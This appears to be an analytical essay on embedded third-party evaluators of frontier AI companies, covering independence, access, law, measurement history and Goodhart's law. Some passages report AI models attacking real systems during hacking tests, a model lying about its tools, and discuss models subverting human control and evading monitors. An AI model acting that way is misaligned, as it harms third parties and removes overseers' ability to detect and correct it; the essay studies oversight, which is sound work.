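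The companies' worries about security have some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Proposals for a better audit

On the day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

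1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. The company does not own or govern them, does no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can make their disagreements public.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only within a time limit.
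4. Companies can't retaliate against unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators get the access that senior employees doing similar risk assessments have, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest customer deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. OpenAI's pilots do not meet the fifth condition. The third condition is less demanding than it sounds, because Anthropic could argue that all its redactions in METR's report protected critical intellectual property. A tighter rule might require a company to let at least one other independent body see the redacted evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

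Several signatories work for organisations that embed evaluators, including METR and Transluce, although they signed in a personal capacity. Their experience is useful, but they would also benefit if companies followed the letter. Narayanan also signed, and his argument that safety is not a property of a model fits well with auditing a company's monitoring and controls.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, treats embedding as a set of seven design choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they disclose, and whom they can alert. Its authors include Charnock, Tlaie and Casper, who also wrote the earlier papers arguing for deeper access. The paper recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the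 models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

Continuous assessment would address a weakness of OpenAI's pilots, which end on dates the company knows in advance. An evaluator who stays for six weeks sees how a company behaves only during that time. Monitoring could lapse afterwards, just as a closed model can change after testing.

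Apollo Research's approach is to break a company's case for safety into claims and test each one. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and builds its safety cases from such claims. In its pilot, Apollo will examine four:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting human control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such subversion.
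3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

This is better than asking whether a model is "aligned", because each claim requires specific evidence: training records for the first, experiments for the second and logs for the third. It also makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, a critic might accept the logs but reject the red teaming.

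But the third claim depends heavily on the fourth, so a reader can't count them as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a model made ten independent attempts at subversion and OpenAI's monitors had a 50% chance of noticing each one. All ten would escape notice about once in a thousand times. If the chance of noticing each were only 5%, that would happen about 60% of the time, and an empty log would be poor evidence that nothing had happened.

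Confidence also falls when a safety case needs every claim to be true. If Apollo were 90% confident in each of the four claims and the possible errors were independent, it could be only 66% confident in all four. That figure could not fall below 60%, no matter how the errors were related. A report that approves four claims one by one should therefore state how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

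### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) separates access from evidence, a distinction that the announcements tend to blur. A company that lets evaluators into its offices gives them a chance to gather evidence, but an announcement that six people have employee-like access is not itself a reason to think a model is safe. The article discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

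In METR's work at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. More access would not have settled this, because Anthropic's own staff already had all of the evidence. They were uncertain because nobody has a good measure of how much AI speeds up research.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is worst at providing repeatable tests, because an evaluator who reads internal documents and interviews engineers is exercising judgement, and two good evaluators could disagree about the same documents. One way to measure how much evaluators disagree would be to give two teams the same access and have them write their conclusions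 before comparing notes. OpenAI's four agreements won't provide this comparison, because each organisation has a different task.

Access does make other evidence much stronger. Transluce will be able to read a large number of transcripts from OpenAI's earlier tests and check whether a judge's labels were right, which an outsider with only the resulting score can't do. The Brookings title is best read to mean that access lets an evaluator learn more, and that readers should judge a report by what the evaluator did with that access.

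### How independent the evaluators are

Money is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence, and the organisations handle it differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside testers regardless of the results, and that some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access from them. It depends on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

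Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation directly, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet for this purpose. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may be fine for debugging a training run, but it should not count as a fourth independent audit.

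An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access. If its reputation depends on seeing inside a leading AI company, it has a reason to avoid annoying that company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An accountant with close ties to a client might have to step aside, and Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

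The critics' strongest point is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't send its supervisors away. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it looks weaker after November, when METR questioned whether the company had missed its own warning threshold and told readers how much evidence it could not show them. Both were uncomfortable to publish, but they were compatible with a conclusion that suited Anthropic, that the risk was low. They therefore do not show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to keep training.

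Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

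Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's findings, but the effect on evaluators may not depend on the answer. Employees will say less if they believe they could be fired for talking to METR. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI's approved lists, announced five weeks later, may reassure the employees on them, who have explicit permission to talk, but everyone else now has a clearer reason to keep quiet.

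### What the law requires

Embedded evaluation is almost entirely voluntary. Companies choose the evaluators, negotiate the terms and can end the arrangement. The table separates companies' voluntary commitments from the laws that cover testing and audits.

| Rule or promise | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them | Binding |
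| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators with appropriate access | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits binding from 2028 |
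| White House accord | Work with independent auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |
| Company pledges of September 2026 | Employee-like access for embedded evaluators | Voluntary |

The EU currently comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act requires evaluations but lets developers carry them out themselves. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to use outside evaluators, unless their model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

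The American state laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

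Illinois goes further. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois statute as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A legal requirement solves part of the problem Gyges raises, because a company can't cancel a mandatory audit. But it doesn't guarantee a good measurement, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without asking whether those tests measure safety.

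A voluntary promise can also become binding, because SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI's framework under that law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also designed to meet the European code. Altman made the September pledge in a post on X. If OpenAI wrote a commitment to employee-like access into the framework, California could enforce it.

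## Whether safety research needs measurement to progress

Evaluators, auditors and lawmakers all assume that testing AI systems helps to make them safer. The usual reason is an argument about how research works:

1. Researchers improve a system by trying changes and keeping the ones that help.
2. To find out whether a change helped, they compare the system with and without it.
3. Teams can build on one another's comparisons only if they share a measure.
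4. Without shared measures, safety researchers therefore can't tell progress from the appearance of progress.

"If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it" is a saying often attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin. The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who call their approach "pragmatic AI safety", advise anyone starting on a new machine-learning problem to define a good metric first. They argue that a metric makes it obvious who did well and reveals improvements too small to notice otherwise. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, which criticizes some existing safety metrics.

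The conclusion is too broad, because people can discover a problem without measuring anything. Anthropic learned from incidents, not from a score, that Mythos 5 might attack real targets during a hacking exercise. But it needed a measure to find out whether later models were better, and its new test showed that two of them took severely harmful actions much less often.

Someone who accepts the argument that safety research needs measurement to progress may become pessimistic about the field. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why people may be unable to tell whether safety research has succeeded, and suggests that the research could be "an unusually difficult sort of science".

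### Shared tests in translation, speech and vision

In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs assessed American research on machine translation. He thought the field suffered from "glamor and deceit" because researchers cared more about theories of language than about how well the programs translated. His criticism nearly ended American work on the subject for decades.

The field recovered in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. Every team works on the same task with the same training data. A referee keeps separate test data hidden, runs each team's program on it and reports the scores, so no team can win with an elegant theory alone. DARPA later used the method for identifying speakers, matching fingerprints and many other problems, and the voice recognition on smartphones descends from this work.

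According to Liberman, error rates in such fields fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. A program that starts with a 40% error rate and cuts it by a fifth every year reaches 4.3% after ten years. The last of those improvements, from 5.4% to 4.3%, affects about one item in a hundred. Someone trying both versions by hand would probably not notice the difference, but a test with 10,000 items would detect it. This is the best evidence for the argument from progress, because shared tests let a field accumulate gains that are too small to notice individually.

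ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did the same for image recognition. Methods that worked well on it usually worked well on other visual tasks, so its scores had the predictive validity that many safety tests lack.

The statistician David Donoho observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used common tasks systematically. The tasks may not have caused the success, because a common task needs answers that a referee can check automatically, and problems with such answers may be easier to solve. A strict demand for measurable results can also hold back research. Pierce's review halted work on a problem that later researchers largely solved, although the methods of the 1960s might have stalled anyway.

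Safety research lacks several of the conditions that made these tests work. Two people transcribing a recording will write nearly the same words, but safety scorers can disagree widely about the same answers. Speech researchers mostly care about the average error, which a moderately large test measures well, but some safety failures are so rare that such a test would usually miss them. A recording stays the same as the software improves, while attackers change their methods and a model may recognise the test. There is often no neutral referee either, because the developer of a closed model usually chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the scores.

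Some safety problems are more like speech recognition than others. Shared contests should work fairly well for testing whether an AI agent revealed a password or sent money to the wrong account, because a program can check the result. It is hard for a program to check whether a conversation made someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

### Thermometers before anyone knew the true temperature

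The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists managed to measure temperature without known correct values to check their readings against. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each thermometer maker kept a private standard.

Agreeing on a scale did not solve the problem. A thermometer shows the volume $Y$ of a liquid, and the user wants the temperature $X$, so the user needs a law

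$$X=f(Y).$$

To test that law, scientists would have needed to know the temperature already. They could mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on every thermometer, but different liquids still gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer showed 50, an alcohol thermometer showed 44 and a water thermometer showed 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, expecting a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while one filled with alcohol showed 33.7 and one filled with water 19.2. However, De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton pointed out in 1808 that nobody had settled whether it does, which made the mixtures of little use for finding the true midpoint.

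In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. He reasoned that they must agree if that type shows the true temperature. In his results, reproduced in NYU's notes, two mercury thermometers made from different glass showed 354.0 and 360.5 when an air thermometer showed 350°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore chose air for high temperatures, without needing a theory of heat. He still used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to make a small correction, because their errors hardly mattered there.

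Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. Barwich and Chang argue in *Sensory Measurements* (2015) that all measurement develops this way, including measurement that relies on human senses. Physicists measured temperature for more than a century without being able to fully justify their measurements. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, who is credited with the saying about measurement, built on that work. After Regnault had done much of his work, Thomson developed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists used it to correct the air thermometer.

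Safety researchers can apply Regnault's test now. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, different benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, much as Regnault's air thermometers agreed with one another, but not on privacy, where they behaved more like mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. Models with planted behaviours could serve as fixed points, like freezing and boiling water, because researchers know what a good test should find in them. But a planted behaviour may be a poor guide to one that arises in ordinary training, so these fixed points would need checking, as the boiling point of water did.

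Agreement between instruments is only a minimum requirement. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas had diverged from an air thermometer by about 3 degrees at 320°C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics preferred other methods. Chang argues that those methods were as poorly founded as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. AI judges that make the same errors when grading answers would also agree with one another.

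The comparison with thermometry fails in part because developers train models to do better on published tests, whereas publishing a thermometer reading does not change the temperature. More than 150 years also passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's results, while AI companies replace their models within months. The history of thermometry shows that a field can learn from crude measures before it can validate them, but safety researchers may not have enough time to do the same.

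### Goodhart's law

A measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. It is probably the most common objection to safety scores, and it covers both mild and severe distortions.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. Each score is the sum of real safety, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and independent error, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average version that is real is, on average,

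$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

With equal variances, half of the lead is real. The score exaggerates the improvement, but users still get a safer model than if the developer had picked a version at random.

Training directly on the test can do much more damage. A model might learn to refuse 520 particular requests for help with fraud and nothing else. Its score would then be perfect, but its behaviour in use would hardly change. Safetywashing gives developers another way to raise a score without working on safety.

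The common task framework partly addresses Goodhart's law by hiding the test data from competitors. This is harder with a closed model, because its developer can log the questions. Researchers also need a second measure to notice when the first has stopped working. OpenAI could see that its Challenging Prompts were missing changes in extremist content only because it also measured real conversations. Goodhart's law is therefore a better reason to keep several tests and protect some of them from optimisation than to stop measuring.

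### The pull of easy counting

Hendrycks and Woodside distrust metrics that rely heavily on human judgement, because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. That caution suited image recognition, but in safety research people have caught many errors that automatic scoring missed, such as the bugs Gringras found by reading raw prompts and answers. Favouring automatic metrics also steers researchers towards harms that a program can detect.

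Researchers tend to test what is convenient. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only risks defined in advance, and most test a single exchange. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question, although companies increasingly sell them as agents. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together don't give people what they need to judge these products, and in particular can't give assurances about how a system will perform for different groups of users.

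The easy tests still have value, but researchers would probably learn more by paying fraud investigators to read a hundred long conversations than by paying for another thousand single-turn prompts. Some important work, such as finding out why an agent broke out of a test, may not produce a score.

### Safety by design or proof

Some engineers would rather build systems whose safety doesn't depend on test scores. They might prove mathematically that a program can't take a particular action, or restrict what a model can access so that its mistakes do little damage. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini describe took this approach.

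A proof shows that a system meets a specification, but someone still has to check that the specification captures the harm. A program proven never to output a certain password might still let a model spell it backwards. Construct validity is therefore a problem even when the proof is correct. The proof also relies on assumptions about the surrounding hardware and software, which engineers can check only by observation.

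Restricting access has a similar weakness. Testers who cut an agent's internet connection don't need to know how often it would attack real targets. But a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the internet during hacking tests, and they attacked real systems. A restriction protects people only if it is in place, so someone has to check that it is.

That check is much easier than estimating how often a model would attack. The main advantage of design and proof is that they replace a very hard measurement with simpler ones. But they have limits. A chatbot has to talk to people to be useful, and restricting its internet access will not stop it from giving them dangerous medical advice.

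### Whether companies act on the findings

Measuring a problem doesn't fix it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for public evidence that AI companies act on what outside evaluators find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.

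They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

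Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that have no credited remedy. A company may fix a problem quietly, or describe the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. If companies had silently dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show which of the 25 credited remedies would have happened anyway. Casper and colleagues claim only that there is limited *public* evidence of consistent responses, which their data support. Casper has argued for deeper access since 2024, and the study recommends formal rules for access, remedies and follow-up like those in aviation or drug safety.

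Other evidence is mixed. AISI's experts now take longer to find universal jailbreaks, which suggests that developers act on at least one kind of finding. But Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Evaluators who depend on that cooperation may have no way to make anyone respond to even an excellent measurement.

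### Necessary, useful, or better than nothing

People who defend measurement may be claiming that it is necessary for progress, that it is useful, or that even poor measurement is better than none. Each claim needs a different argument.

Whether safety research needs measurement to progress depends partly on what counts as measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers have reached little consensus on how to define it or on what people can measure. If any systematic observation counts, it is hard to see how anyone could knowingly make AI safer without it. The claim that progress requires measurement is false if only a validated score counts, because Regnault improved thermometers and Anthropic discovered a serious failure without one. The narrower, defensible claim is that researchers who say a harm has become less frequent need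 some way to count it.

The case that measurement is useful is much stronger. By replaying conversations, OpenAI correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools more often than its predecessor. Experiments with password-locked models showed which methods bring out hidden abilities. AISI thinks the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but says they can provide a snapshot of its capabilities and vulnerabilities.

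Poor measurement is better than none only in some circumstances. Suppose that a new model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, that releasing an unsafe model costs 10 units, and that delaying a safe one costs 1. A weak test passes 90% of safe models but also 80% of unsafe ones. A company that releases every model that passes has an expected cost of

$$0.3\times0.8\times10+0.7\times0.1\times1=2.47.$$

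The weak test is an improvement if the company would otherwise have released the model untested, at an expected loss of 3. But if the company would otherwise have waited, at an expected loss of 0.7, the test more than triples the expected loss by giving the company a reason to release the model.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes an objection that fits this second case. It argues that evaluation organisations let companies continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Reversing the burden would be difficult if test results were the only acceptable proof, because no practical number of tests can rule out very rare harms. Companies would also need to offer other evidence, such as restrictions that outsiders could inspect.

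The weak test does no harm to someone who knows its error rates. In the example, a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 30% to only about 28%, so a company that understood the test would still wait.
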